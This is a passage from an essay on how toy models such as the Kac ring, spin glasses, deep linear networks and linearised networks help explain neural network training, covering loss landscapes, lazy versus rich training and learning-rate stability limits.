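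Luczak (2017), in *Talk about toy models*, goes further and argues that toy models can do important work without representing anything. His example is the Kac ring, which the mathematician Mark Kac introduced in 1959 to clarify how irreversible behaviour can arise from reversible laws. A ring has N sites, each with a white or black ball, and a fraction μ of the links between neighbouring sites carry a marker. At every step each ball moves one site clockwise, and it changes colour if it crosses a marker. Suppose all the balls start white and the markers are in random places. For the first N steps, the average excess of white over black balls, as a share of all the balls, is

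(1 − 2μ)^t

after t steps. With markers on a tenth of the links, the excess is 80% after one step and about 11% after ten, so the ring seems to settle into an even mixture as a gas does. After 2N steps, however, each ball has crossed every marker exactly twice, and all the balls are white again.

The ring is a counterexample to the claim that a reversible rule can never produce behaviour that looks irreversible, and it would be one even if it represented nothing. Luczak seems right on this point. Jebeile (2020), in *The Kac Ring or the Art of Making Idealisations*, argues that each of Kac's idealisations preserves the ring's ability to represent the general properties of irreversibility. Her view fits better when someone uses the ring to explain why real gases reach equilibrium, because the ring then has to represent those gases.

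Roberto Fumagalli is more sceptical. In *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015) and *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016), he argues that models with no resemblance or other such link to the world cannot, by themselves, justifiably change our confidence about what is necessary or impossible in real systems. Some philosophers claim that these "minimal models" can, but Fumagalli argues that we would also need information or assumptions about those systems.

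Whether he is right about Schelling depends on the claim we want to test. The grid alone refutes the claim that a population of mildly prejudiced agents could never segregate. To test a claim about Chicago, we also need to know whether its residents can move when they wish and whether they know who lives nearby. Wilson's high-degree polynomial has the same limits. It refutes the principle that anything flexible enough to fit noise must generalise badly, but it doesn't show on its own that neural networks generalise for the same reason.

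Fumagalli defines a minimal model so strictly that, as he notes, few models may satisfy the definition. He adds that his criticism does not directly apply to Batterman and Rice (2014), whose *Minimal Model Explanations* uses the term more loosely. They argue that a minimal model explains real systems because we have a further account of why the details that distinguish it from those systems are irrelevant, not because it has features in common with them. Physicists say that systems with the same large-scale behaviour, despite different details, belong to the same universality class.

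Sums of random numbers are an elementary example. The total of many coin tosses and the total of many die throws follow nearly the same bell curve. Excess kurtosis measures one way in which a distribution differs from a bell curve, for which it is 0. It is −2 for one toss of a fair coin and about −1.27 for one throw of a die. Each time we double the number of tosses or throws, the excess kurtosis halves, so after ten doublings it is about −0.002 for coins and −0.001 for dice. This shrinkage helps explain why coins can stand in for dice when we study the shape of large totals.

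Coins and dice arguably do share the features that matter, such as independent throws and a finite spread, and the explanation may work through these features. This makes little difference in practice, because somebody still has to show which details are irrelevant. Franklin shows how hard this is even in the physics of phase transitions, where universality is a central idea. Physicists calculate the exponents that describe such transitions with the renormalisation group, a set of techniques for removing small-scale detail step by step. There are two versions, field-theoretic and real-space, and Franklin argues that only the first explains why different materials share their exponents.

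Nobody has a comparable derivation showing that a toy network and a language model belong to the same class. Without one, calling the toy network a minimal model only expresses the hope that the details it leaves out are irrelevant.

### Toy networks are networks

A toy network is often a real neural network that happens to be small, whereas Schelling's grid is not a small city. The two-weight network follows the same gradient descent rule that engineers use on large ones. By the standard of Reutlinger and colleagues, it is embedded about as firmly as a model can be, because engineers wrote the rule into the program and do not have to infer it from observations.

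This gives deep learning researchers an advantage over economists. The researchers can measure the same quantity, such as sharpness, in the toy and in the target. They can also build intermediate systems, which Schelling could not do between his grid and a real city like Chicago. By adding units, layers or more realistic data one change at a time, they can find the step at which a result disappears.

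But a toy network may be too small to show the behaviour we want to explain, just as a single water molecule cannot freeze, although it obeys the same laws as a lake. One training example determines what the two-weight network computes, so every solution with zero loss gives the same outputs on new inputs. Even a complete understanding of this network therefore cannot explain why training a large network finds a function that generalises, when very many functions fit the training data, including useless ones.

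Newton's theory helps us judge toy models because we can use it to estimate how much an omission matters. Leaving a small planet out of the calculation, for example, leaves out a small force. We know the gradient descent rule, but nobody has an equally general way to estimate how much changes when we leave out layers, units or most of the data.

Some toy models, such as deep linear networks, also use different equations from the real system. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (Páez, 2024) discusses another kind, simple rule lists and decision trees that approximate the outputs of one opaque model. Because the surrogate's target is itself a model, researchers can compare the two on as many inputs as they like. Agreement on outputs is still weak evidence that they work the same way, because the surrogate only has to reproduce correlations.

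### The spin-glass model of 2015

One of the best-known toy models in deep learning theory came from physics. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2015), Anna Choromanska and colleagues tried to explain why gradient descent so rarely gets stuck at a bad local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than at all nearby points but much higher than its lowest value. They compared the loss with the energy of a spin glass, a magnetic material whose atoms interact with random strengths, so that some pairs tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions. No arrangement of the atoms can satisfy all these tendencies at once, and the energy can have an enormous number of local minima.

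The derivation starts from a network of ReLU units, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Apart from a constant factor, the output of such a network is exactly a sum over all the paths p that lead from an input to the output:

output = Σ x_p a_p w_p1 w_p2 … w_pH

Here x_p is the input where the path begins, the w's are the H weights along it, and a_p is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise. The two-weight network has only one path, which is always active, so its output is w₁w₂x.

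Then come the assumptions. Choromanska and colleagues treated each a_p as a coin toss with a fixed bias, independent of the inputs and weights. They gave every path its own random input from a bell curve. They also assumed that many weights are redundant and spread evenly over the paths, and they fixed the sum of the squared weights. Apart from a shift and a rescaling, the loss becomes

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) w(i₁) … w(i_H)

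where the sum runs over all choices of H indices between 1 and Λ, the squared weights add up to Λ, and the X's are independent random numbers from a bell curve. Λ grows with the size of the network. This is the energy of a "spherical" spin glass, and for H of 3 or more, mathematicians had already worked out where its minima lie.

Their result depends on curvature. A level point is a local minimum only if the surface curves upwards in every direction from it. At a level point where the loss is −EΛ, the Hessian behaves like a random matrix plus a constant shift. For large Λ its eigenvalues fill the range

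HE − 2√(H(H−1)) to HE + 2√(H(H−1))

These are all positive only if E is greater than 2√((H−1)/H). With H = 3, this threshold is about 1.633, while E is about 1.657 at the lowest point of the landscape and close to 0 at random starting weights. Practically every local minimum therefore achieves more than 98% of the possible reduction in loss, and almost all the level points at higher loss are saddles. Choromanska and colleagues predicted that large networks would behave this way and that bad local minima would be a problem only for small ones.

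To test this, they trained a thousand networks at each of several sizes, with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units, on images of digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. As predicted, test losses varied less between runs in the larger networks. But the experiment hardly tested the explanation, because one hidden layer corresponds to H = 2, for which the spin glass has a single pair of minima rather than a band of them.

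The assumptions are badly wrong for real networks. Whether a unit is active depends on its inputs and weights, so a_p cannot be independent of them. All the paths that start at one pixel carry the same number, so their inputs are not independent of each other either. The coin tosses also remove the nonlinearity, because the average output over the tosses is that of a deep linear network multiplied by a constant. Choromanska, LeCun and Gérard Ben Arous knew the assumptions were unrealistic and posed their removal as an open problem the same year.

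*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) drops most of the spin-glass model's assumptions and still proves that every local minimum is a global one. The proof needs none of them for deep linear networks, but for nonlinear networks it keeps the assumption of independent coin tosses. Without that assumption, the conclusion can fail. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2018) studies networks learning to imitate another network of the same size, and proves with a computer's help that bad local minima exist when the networks have between 6 and 20 hidden units. In the paper's experiments, larger networks ended up in such minima more often, the opposite of what the spin-glass model would suggest. Giving the learner one or two extra units made these minima much rarer, so the number of spare units seems to matter more than size.

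In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) used methods from the physics of glasses to follow training directly. Networks with too few weights for their task behaved like a glass. In networks with plenty of weights, training slowed because more and more directions became flat, and the landscape had different statistics from a glass's. Mode connectivity is also evidence against the spin-glass picture, since the deep minima of this spin glass have high barriers between them, not low-loss paths.

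Researchers still largely accept that bad local minima are seldom the main obstacle for large networks, and they still use random matrices to study the Hessian, but they no longer describe the landscape as a spin glass. The spin glass model remains a good how-possibly explanation because it shows that size and randomness alone can make bad minima rare. Reutlinger and colleagues class the income model as autonomous because its mathematics comes from statistical physics, and the evidence for statistical physics is about matter, so it doesn't support a model of income. The same reasoning applies to the spin glass model of neural networks.

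### Checks for transfer

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, complains of a "transfer gap" in deep learning theory: theorems about idealised cases rarely yield observable predictions about real networks. The philosophers' arguments and the history of the spin-glass model suggest some ways to check whether a result about an idealised case also holds in a real network.

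1. Relax one idealisation at a time. Schelling's result survives many changes to his model, but it is sensitive to replacing the sharp 30% threshold with a gradual preference. The spin-glass result depends on the independence of the paths, which no real network has.

2. Remove the supposed cause from the real system. If the effect remains, as segregation probably would without mild preferences, the toy has at best identified a possible cause. Engineers can often do this by retraining a network, which makes the check much easier for them than for sociologists.

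3. Build systems between the toy and the target, and see whether the two grow more alike with size. The difference between coins and dice shrinks at a known rate. If the gap between a toy and a series of larger networks stays the same or widens, the missing details matter.

4. Compare the mechanism as well as the outcome. The spin-glass model was right that separate runs end at similar losses, but wrong about the barriers between their solutions.

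5. Derive a new prediction and test it in the real network, preferably one that rival explanations do not share. Diaz-Rodriguez calls such a prediction a signature. One of his examples is mixup, a method of training on blends of two examples and their labels. In two-dimensional toys it straightens the boundaries between classes. The signature in a large network is that the score for a label should change roughly in proportion as one picture blends into another.

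Diaz-Rodriguez accepts a rough trend with some exceptions as a signature. But he asks researchers to also test a change that should make no difference if their idea is right, because an effect that appears whatever they change gives them no reason to prefer their explanation.

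## What do linear models reveal about real networks, and where do they fail?

Linear models suit these checks because theorists can solve them exactly and then add back what the models leave out. The two kinds, deep linear networks and linearised networks, have little in common, since the first are linear only in their input and the second only in their weights.

### How a deep linear network learns

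The two-weight network is the smallest deep linear network. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that, under certain conditions, training a large deep linear network amounts to training many two-weight networks side by side.

Their network has one hidden layer and outputs W₂W₁x, where x is now a list of input numbers and W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. The loss is the squared error. If the learning rate η is small, the separate steps blur into smooth motion. Writing τ for 1/η and measuring time t in steps, gradient descent becomes

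τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁V)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁V)W₁ᵀ

The data affect training only through two matrices. V describes how the inputs vary together, and C describes how the correct outputs vary with the inputs. Two datasets with the same V and C produce the same training run from the same starting weights, even if they differ in other ways.

To simplify the problem, Saxe and colleagues then assume whitened inputs, which have been transformed so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. This makes V the identity matrix. Next, they split C into modes by singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two are associated.

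The next assumption is that the weights start out aligned, so that each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer. The modes then never interfere with one another. If a is the strength of the connection from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the strength from there to its output pattern, then

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

These are the equations of the two-weight network, with s in place of the correct answer 1.

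Finally, they assume that the layers start balanced, with a = b. Let u = ab be the strength of the mode in the whole network. The product rule gives τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − ab), and since a² and b² both equal u,

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow when u is near zero, fastest at u = s/2, and slow again as u approaches s. The time that a mode takes to grow from u₀ to u₁ is

t = (τ/2s) ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))]

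Suppose two modes start at u₀ = 0.001, one with s = 4 and one with s = 1. The stronger mode reaches half its final strength after (τ/8) ln 3999, or about 1.04τ. The weaker one takes (τ/2) ln 999, or about 3.45τ. With η = 0.01, these times are roughly 100 and 350 steps.

The stronger mode climbs from 10% to 90% of its final strength between 0.76τ and 1.31τ, and at the end of that climb the weaker mode has reached only 1.4% of its own. The loss from the two modes, ½(s − u)² for each, therefore falls quickly from about 8.5 to about 0.5. It stays near 0.5 until the network learns the weaker mode, then drops towards zero. One short equation thus produces the kind of plateaus and sudden drops that people often see when they train large networks.

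The plateau and the differences in learning time between modes also depend on depth. A network with a single layer of weights can compute the same functions, but with whitened inputs the strength u of each mode obeys τ du/dt = s − u, where s is the mode's singular value. Every mode therefore reaches half strength at 0.69τ, whatever the value of s, and there is no plateau. In the two-layer network, a mode has a weight in each layer, a and b, and each grows slowly while the other is small.

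More layers strengthen the effect. For D balanced layers of weights, Saxe and colleagues derive

τ du/dt = D u^(2 − 2/D) (s − u)

With u = 0.001 and s = 1, the right-hand side is about 1 for one layer, 0.002 for two and 0.0003 for three, so each added layer slows the start of learning.

### How far the solution carries over

Nobody who trains a real network starts with aligned weights, since that would mean computing the singular value decomposition of the data first. The formula also requires squared error, whitened inputs, balanced layers and a small learning rate. (With large steps, even a product of two weights can behave chaotically.) The useful question is how wrong the formula becomes when some of these conditions fail.

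Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 features each. They generated the features from a branching tree, so that items on nearby branches shared more of them. A linear network with small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, although it learned the modes somewhat late because they competed for hidden units. The formula was also a reasonable approximation for a network with tanh units, which respond almost linearly to small inputs and level off for large ones.

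Tanh makes this a fairly easy test, because a tanh network with small weights starts out almost perfectly linear (tanh(0.1) is about 0.0997). A ReLU unit has a kink at zero however small its weights are. Saxe and colleagues warn that the agreement probably depends on the task, and they caution against expecting the solution to stay accurate once a network becomes properly nonlinear.

The same model has had some success in psychology. According to *Neural networks* (2023), a review chapter, a later analysis by Saxe and others found that deep linear networks qualitatively capture much of how children's knowledge of categories develops. One example is progressive differentiation, in which children separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, before narrower ones. In data generated from a tree, the broadest split tends to have the largest singular value because it involves the most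 items, so the network learns it first. This is a good how-possibly explanation because it shows that stages of development need neither a built-in timetable nor nonlinear units, but it isn't evidence that children learn by gradient descent.

The linear theory also led to advice about starting weights. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with up to 100 layers on handwritten digits. Deeper networks needed more training steps when the starting weights were drawn independently at random, at the scale then recommended. The number of steps stopped growing with depth when they used random orthogonal matrices, which rotate their input without stretching it. Multiplying many independent random matrices produces a matrix that stretches a few directions enormously and squashes the rest. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because their product is also orthogonal.

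They then calculated how error signals travel back through 100-layer tanh networks with orthogonal starting weights. At one scale of the weights, the signals neither vanished nor exploded. This result holds with the nonlinearity included, whereas the formula for learning times does not always do so. However, it only describes the network before training.

### No bad minima, until the units bend

Deep linear networks also have an unusually benign loss landscape. The loss depends on the weights only through their product, and it is a bowl-shaped function of that product. If the layers are wide enough for the product to be any matrix, then whenever the product does not minimize the loss, some small change to the weights lowers the loss.

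Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that, under certain conditions, every local minimum of the loss of a linear network with one hidden layer is a global minimum. They conjectured that the same was true of deeper networks. Kawaguchi's theorem confirmed this for any depth and any widths, including layers too narrow for the simple argument above, and showed that every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle. The proof assumes squared error, no more outputs than inputs, and some mild conditions on the data.

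Saddles can still make training slow. The two-weight loss, ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², has a saddle at the origin with curvature −1 along one diagonal, so weights that start on that diagonal near the origin soon move away from the origin. With a third weight, the loss is ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², and every second derivative at the origin is zero. If all the weights are 0.01, the slope for each weight is about −0.01 in the two-weight network but −0.0001 in the three-weight network. Kawaguchi showed that linear networks with two or more hidden layers have saddles without any negative curvature.

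Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, extended the result on local minima from squared error to every convex, differentiable loss, for networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input or the output. They also showed that a deep linear network can have bad local minima if the loss is convex but not differentiable.

A kink in the network's own units disrupts the loss landscape more. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, studied units that multiply positive inputs by one slope and negative inputs by another. ReLU is an example, with slopes 1 and 0, but the slopes can be as close as 1.01 and 1. Their networks had a single output and one hidden layer of at least two such units, and were trained with squared error on distinct data points. If no linear function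 fits the data perfectly, the landscape has infinitely many non-global local minima with the same loss as the best linear fit.

Three data points are enough to see why. Let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1 and the correct outputs 0, 1 and 0, which form a tent. The best straight line is flat at ⅓, and its loss is ⅓. Two ReLU units can fit the tent exactly with

output = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Suppose instead that both hidden units compute ReLU(x + 2), their output weights are zero, and the output bias is ⅓. Since x + 2 is positive at all three data points, both units act as linear units there. After any small enough change to the weights, the units' inputs are still positive and the output on the data is still a straight line in x. No straight line has a loss below ⅓, so the network is at a local minimum, even though other weights would fit the data perfectly.

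The same construction works for units h with slopes 1.01 and 1. Because h(x) + h(−x) = 0.01|x|, the network can still produce the tent, as 1 − 100h(x) − 100h(−x). If both slopes are exactly 1, no tent is possible and the flat line is the global minimum. The bend in the units leaves this minimum where it was and creates a much better one far away, at large weights.

The effect also occurs with units that aren't made of two straight pieces. In a second theorem, Yun and colleagues place three equally spaced points on a line in the plane, again with correct outputs 0, 1 and 0. They prove that a network with two hidden units that use sigmoid, tanh or any of several other common nonlinear functions has a local minimum at a loss of ⅓, even though a perfect fit exists.

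These theorems show that the absence of bad local minima in deep linear networks doesn't imply their absence in real networks, even almost linear ones. The bad minima in the first theorem are still exactly as good as the best linear model.

The theorems don't show how often training ends up in bad local minima. Yun and colleagues leave open how much worse these generally are than the global minimum, and which paths gradient descent takes. They cite work by Simon Du and others showing that gradient descent on a small convolutional network reaches the global minimum with probability at least ¼, even though the network can have a bad local minimum. Safran and Shamir's experiments, in which training did get stuck, give more direct evidence on whether such minima matter in practice.

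### Networks that are linear in their weights

A linearised network starts from the opposite simplification. Take a nonlinear network with output f(x; w) and starting weights w₀, and keep only the first-order change in the weights:

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the network's output, not its loss, with respect to the weights. It is evaluated only at the initial weights w₀, so the formula is linear in w, but ∇f(x; w₀) can depend on x in a complicated way.

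To see how such a network learns, suppose that its output for some input x′ is too high by an amount e. A gradient step on that example changes the weights by −ηe∇f(x′; w₀). The output for any other input x then changes by −ηeK(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀)

This function is the neural tangent kernel, introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). It measures how much correcting the output for x′ changes the output for x. For the two-weight network, ∇f is (w₂x, w₁x), so the kernel is (w₁² + w₂²)xx′.

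Linearising a network fixes its kernel, which would otherwise change with the weights, and makes training with squared error easy to solve. The errors on the training examples split into components, each with its own number λ, and a component shrinks by the factor e^(−λt/τ) in time t. A component with λ = 4 halves after 0.17τ, and one with λ = 1 halves after 0.69τ. Both start shrinking immediately, so there is no plateau. As in a deep linear network, some components are learned before others, but here the order depends only on the inputs and the architecture. In a deep linear network it also depends on the labels, through the singular values.

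Jacot and colleagues proved that very wide networks can behave like linear models. As the hidden layers of a fully connected network grow towards infinite width, the kernel at the random starting weights approaches a limit that depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the starting weights. In this limit, the kernel also stays the same throughout training.

A rough calculation shows why. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, whose output is the sum of their contributions divided by √m, a small change in one weight changes the output by about 1/√m times as much. If every weight moves by about 1/√m in the direction that reduces the error, the combined effect is about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1, which is enough to correct an ordinary error. With 10,000 hidden units, each weight needs to move by only about 0.01. The gradients hardly change over such short distances,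 so the first-order approximation remains good. As Jacot and colleagues point out, the hidden layers still take part in the learning, because many tiny changes add up even though each unit responds to its inputs almost exactly as it did at the start.

Networks in this regime are about as well understood as any nonlinear networks. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can accurately predict these networks' average error on new data for any target function, given the structure of the inputs. The predictions come from the mathematics of kernel regression, an older method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. These predictions show how a network's architecture makes some functions easier to learn than others. Linearised networks also reproduce some scaling laws and double descent, in which the test error rises and then falls again as a model grows.

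Linear models even reproduce the random-label puzzle. Jacot and colleagues note that kernel methods, too, can fit random labels and still generalise well from real ones. This is consistent with Wilson's argument that the puzzle is not peculiar to neural networks.

### Lazy and rich training

Width is only one way to get this behaviour. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced it to scale and called it lazy training. They showed that almost any model trains lazily if its output is close to zero at the start and someone then multiplies the output by a large enough factor, because small movements of the weights are then enough to fit the data. For squared error, they measure laziness with the number

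κ = (starting error) × (size of the second derivatives of the output) / (size of its gradient)²

Training is lazy when κ is much smaller than 1. We can check this by hand for the two-weight network. The next table gives κ for three starting points, and the kernel K(1, 1) at the start and end of training with small steps.

| Starting weights | κ | Kernel at the start | Kernel at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
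| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 0.25 | 4 | 4.47 |
| (10, 0) | 0.01 | 100 | 100.02 |

When training starts from (0.5, 0.5), the kernel quadruples and the linearised network is a poor guide. When it starts from (10, 0), the kernel changes by only 0.02%. In that run, w₂ moves by 0.1, which accounts for nearly all the change in the network's function, while w₁ moves by only about 0.0005. Both runs reach zero loss and compute the same function, so you couldn't tell them apart from their final outputs.

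In larger networks the difference does show in the outputs. Chizat and colleagues demonstrated this by training a student network on answers generated by a teacher network. The teacher had three ReLU units, and the student was a larger ReLU network with one hidden layer. Because the networks took only two input numbers, the researchers could plot each hidden unit's weights as a point in the plane and watch it move. With small starting weights, the student's units turned until they pointed in the same directions as the teacher's, but with large starting weights they barely moved. The training loss came close to zero in both cases.

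They then repeated the experiment with 100 input numbers and measured the error on new data. The error rose as they increased the size of the starting weights, then levelled off at the error of the linearised network. Simon and colleagues reproduced the two-dimensional version with a student of 200 units, changing only a factor that multiplies the output. With this factor at 0.1, the student's weights grew and gathered around the teacher's directions. At 30, they hardly moved, although the loss fell. Researchers call the kind of training seen at 0.1 rich and describe it as feature learning. Definitions of feature learning vary, but Simon and colleagues say everyone agrees that the hidden units' responses to a given input must at least change during training.

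Linearised networks need so much data because they do not learn features. The random starting weights favour no direction in the input, so the kernel treats all directions alike throughout training. Suppose the target function is a cubic that depends on a single direction in a space of 100 input numbers. A general cubic in 100 variables has 171,700 third-degree terms, and the kernel does not favour the few functions that vary along only one direction, so the learner needs examples roughly in proportion to the number of terms. A network that learns features can find the direction, which takes 100 numbers to specify, and then only has to fit a curve. Theorists have proved for several targets of this kind that fully nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods. A theory that treats all networks as linearised therefore overestimates how much data they need.

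Chizat and colleagues also made ordinary convolutional networks for images lazier, and the networks got worse until they did no better than some classical linear methods. If laziness explained their success, making them lazier should not have hurt. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning on difficult tasks with high-dimensional inputs.

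The linearised network may still describe some real training well. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained language model to a new task, is close to linear in the weights. That seems plausible, since the model has already learned useful features and may need to change little.

Chizat and colleagues' criterion also accounts for the two ways, mentioned earlier, of scaling the final layer of a very wide network. With the 1/width scaling, each weight affects the output less and has to move much further. For a network with one hidden layer whose output carries a factor α(m), they bound the average κ by a constant times

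1/√m + 1/(m α(m))

With α = 1/√m, both terms vanish as m grows, and training becomes lazy. With α = 1/m, the second term stays at 1, and wide networks can learn features. The maximal update parameterisation extends this scaling to deep networks. The early results on infinite width thus described one way of taking the limit, which turned out not to be the most important one in practice.

### Should theorists solve linear models first?

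Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* that theorists have underrated models like the two-weight network. They want new studies to prioritize how layers interact during training over nonlinear units, until researchers know how much such models can explain. Their central idea, the dynamical feedback principle, is that the size of one layer determines how fast the others change. They apply it to four phenomena in nonlinear networks, and the quality of the evidence varies considerably among them.

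The first is emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as a model trains for longer or grows. Nam and colleagues describe a network that learns many parity tasks, each of which asks whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Some tasks are common in the data and others rare, with frequencies that follow a power law. The linear model of this network is

f(x) = Σ a_k b_k g_k(x)

where g_k is a ready-made solution to task k. Each product a_k b_k follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode in Saxe's network, and rarer tasks rise later. After the researchers had fitted the model to the first skill, it accurately tracked when a ReLU network with two layers acquired the others, as training time, data or the number of weights increased.

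The model does predict the behavior of a nonlinear network, but it starts with the solutions g_k built in, and no linear function of the bits can compute them. It therefore explains when skills appear but not how the network finds them. The ReLU network is also small and trained on an artificial task, so this result doesn't establish whether large language models acquire abilities in the same way.

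In neural collapse, all images of one class come to produce nearly the same responses in an image classifier's last hidden layer by the end of training, and the responses to different classes point in evenly spaced directions. For the ten classes of CIFAR10, a layer of hundreds of units ends up with only ten clusters. Theorists model this by treating the responses as numbers that training can adjust freely, which makes the output a product of two matrices. In such a product, a quantity like w₁² − w₂² stays constant during training. If the weights start small, the two matrices must therefore remain balanced, so the responses cannot use more directions than the labels require. Nam and colleagues present this derivation as informal and refer to rigorous proofs for the simplified model. The model's weak point is its assumption that the layers below can produce whatever responses the last layer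 needs. This may be roughly true of very large networks, but the model cannot explain why.

The principle also covers the difference between lazy and rich training. A start at (10, 0) is lazy because the large weight receives almost no gradient and barely changes. In a deep nonlinear network, it matters which layers start with large weights, because a network that trains only its last layer cannot learn features. Nam and colleagues report that when Kunin and others increased the initial weights in the later layers of convolutional networks, learning shifted to the earlier layers and the networks learned features better.

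The best evidence concerns grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly but starts to generalise only much later. Researchers first saw it in small networks that learned arithmetic, and many thought it was peculiar to such tasks. Several groups now explain it as a slow change from lazy training, in which the network fits the data but generalises badly, to rich training, in which it learns features. If so, a network that starts in the rich regime should generalise without the delay. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues tested this by scaling down the output, and the delay disappeared both in a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on modular addition. The toy model identified a cause that researchers could then remove from nonlinear networks, but it does not show which method of addition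 the transformer eventually learns.

Nam and colleagues concede that some phenomena may require nonlinear units. Bad local minima are one example, since the theorems of Yun and colleagues show that they appear only when the units are nonlinear. The advice to start with linear models still seems sound to me, in the way that a control comes before the main experiment. If a plateau appears in a linear network, then nonlinear units are not necessary for plateaus. But a plateau in a ReLU network may have a different cause, and finding out requires intervening in the ReLU network.

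### Models that are nonlinear in both

The next step is a solvable model that is nonlinear in both its input and its weights. Nam and colleagues suggest treating the nonlinearity as a small correction to a solved linear model, as physicists treat the slight pull of planets on one another. This may fail in cases like the tent, because a calculation that assumes small departures from the linear network would never reach the perfect solution. When the units have slopes of 1.01 and 1, that solution multiplies their outputs by 100, and the factor must grow as the slopes get closer.

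Theorists can also describe a ReLU network as a set of linear modules that different inputs switch on and off, because the network is a deep linear network as long as the same ReLU units are active. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses this description to develop a theory of feature learning in ReLU networks, applying Saxe's equations to the modules. The switching is hard to model because training changes which units respond to which inputs.

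Simon and colleagues survey a growing number of other solvable cases. Several papers from 2025 give exact results on networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input, including their training dynamics and scaling laws. These networks are closely related to linear ones. If each unit adds (w·x)² to the output, the network computes xᵀWᵀWx, where the rows of W are the units' weights. As in a linear network, the output is linear in a product of weight matrices, but here it is quadratic in x. Other researchers have solved simplified versions of attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different positions in a text, as well as models of how networks memorise associations. Others have derived improved scaling laws for networks that learn features.

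Each of these models captures a particular nonlinear effect, and Simon and colleagues say that no unified framework has emerged. The models also rely on assumptions about the data, often that the inputs are normally distributed and that the correct answer depends on only a few directions in the input space. Natural images and text do not satisfy such assumptions, and it is hard to tell which of the solved effects would still occur without them.

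Linear models also leave open why depth matters. Nam and colleagues note that the starting weights can concentrate feature learning in a few layers or spread it over many, and they ask whether these networks generalise differently. If they do not, depth may matter mainly because of how it changes the course of training. Deep linear networks cannot settle this alone, since a single linear layer can compute any function they can.

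## How do hyperparameters change the loss landscape that training meets?

Adding a layer to a linear network changes its loss landscape, for example by removing the curvature at the saddle. Width, regularisation and the choice of loss function also change the landscape, because they all enter the formula for the loss. The learning rate and batch size do not change the landscape, but they affect which parts of it a training run visits.

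In the two-weight network, regularisation changes where the minima are. The loss, ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², is zero all along a curved valley floor. Adding a penalty on large weights, 0.05(w₁² + w₂²), makes the floor uneven and leaves only two minima, near (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95). Raising the coefficient above 0.5 turns the saddle at the origin into the lowest point, where the network outputs zero for every input.

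The choice of loss function also changes the landscape. Engineers usually train classifiers on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes and a probability of p for the correct one, the curvature of this loss with respect to the network's output score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the landscape tends to flatten where the network is confident and right. Squared error has the same curvature at every output, so it lacks this effect.

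### The stability limit

The learning rate restricts where training can settle. Take a loss with one weight x and constant curvature λ, so that L = ½λx² and the slope is λx. A step of gradient descent is then

x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

The error shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means λ < 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. If the curvature is 19, each step overshoots the bottom but still shrinks the error to 0.9 times its previous size. If the curvature is 21, each step overshoots so far that the error grows to 1.1 times its previous size. After 50 steps, the error is about half a per cent of its original size in the first case and 117 times in the second.

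On a quadratic loss with many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate one-weight problem, so the largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, determines whether training is stable. In its simplest version, momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. This raises the limit on sharpness to (2 + 2β)/η, which is 38 when η = 0.1 and β = 0.9.

A neural network's loss is approximately quadratic over short distances. Textbooks therefore advised keeping the learning rate η below 2 divided by the sharpness, and ideally at 1 divided by the sharpness. By this reasoning, successful training should stay in regions where the sharpness is below 2/η, and the loss should fall at every step.

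### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured how sharpness changes during training. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR10 images, using full-batch gradient descent to avoid noise from random batches. With a very small learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training without reaching the limit of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

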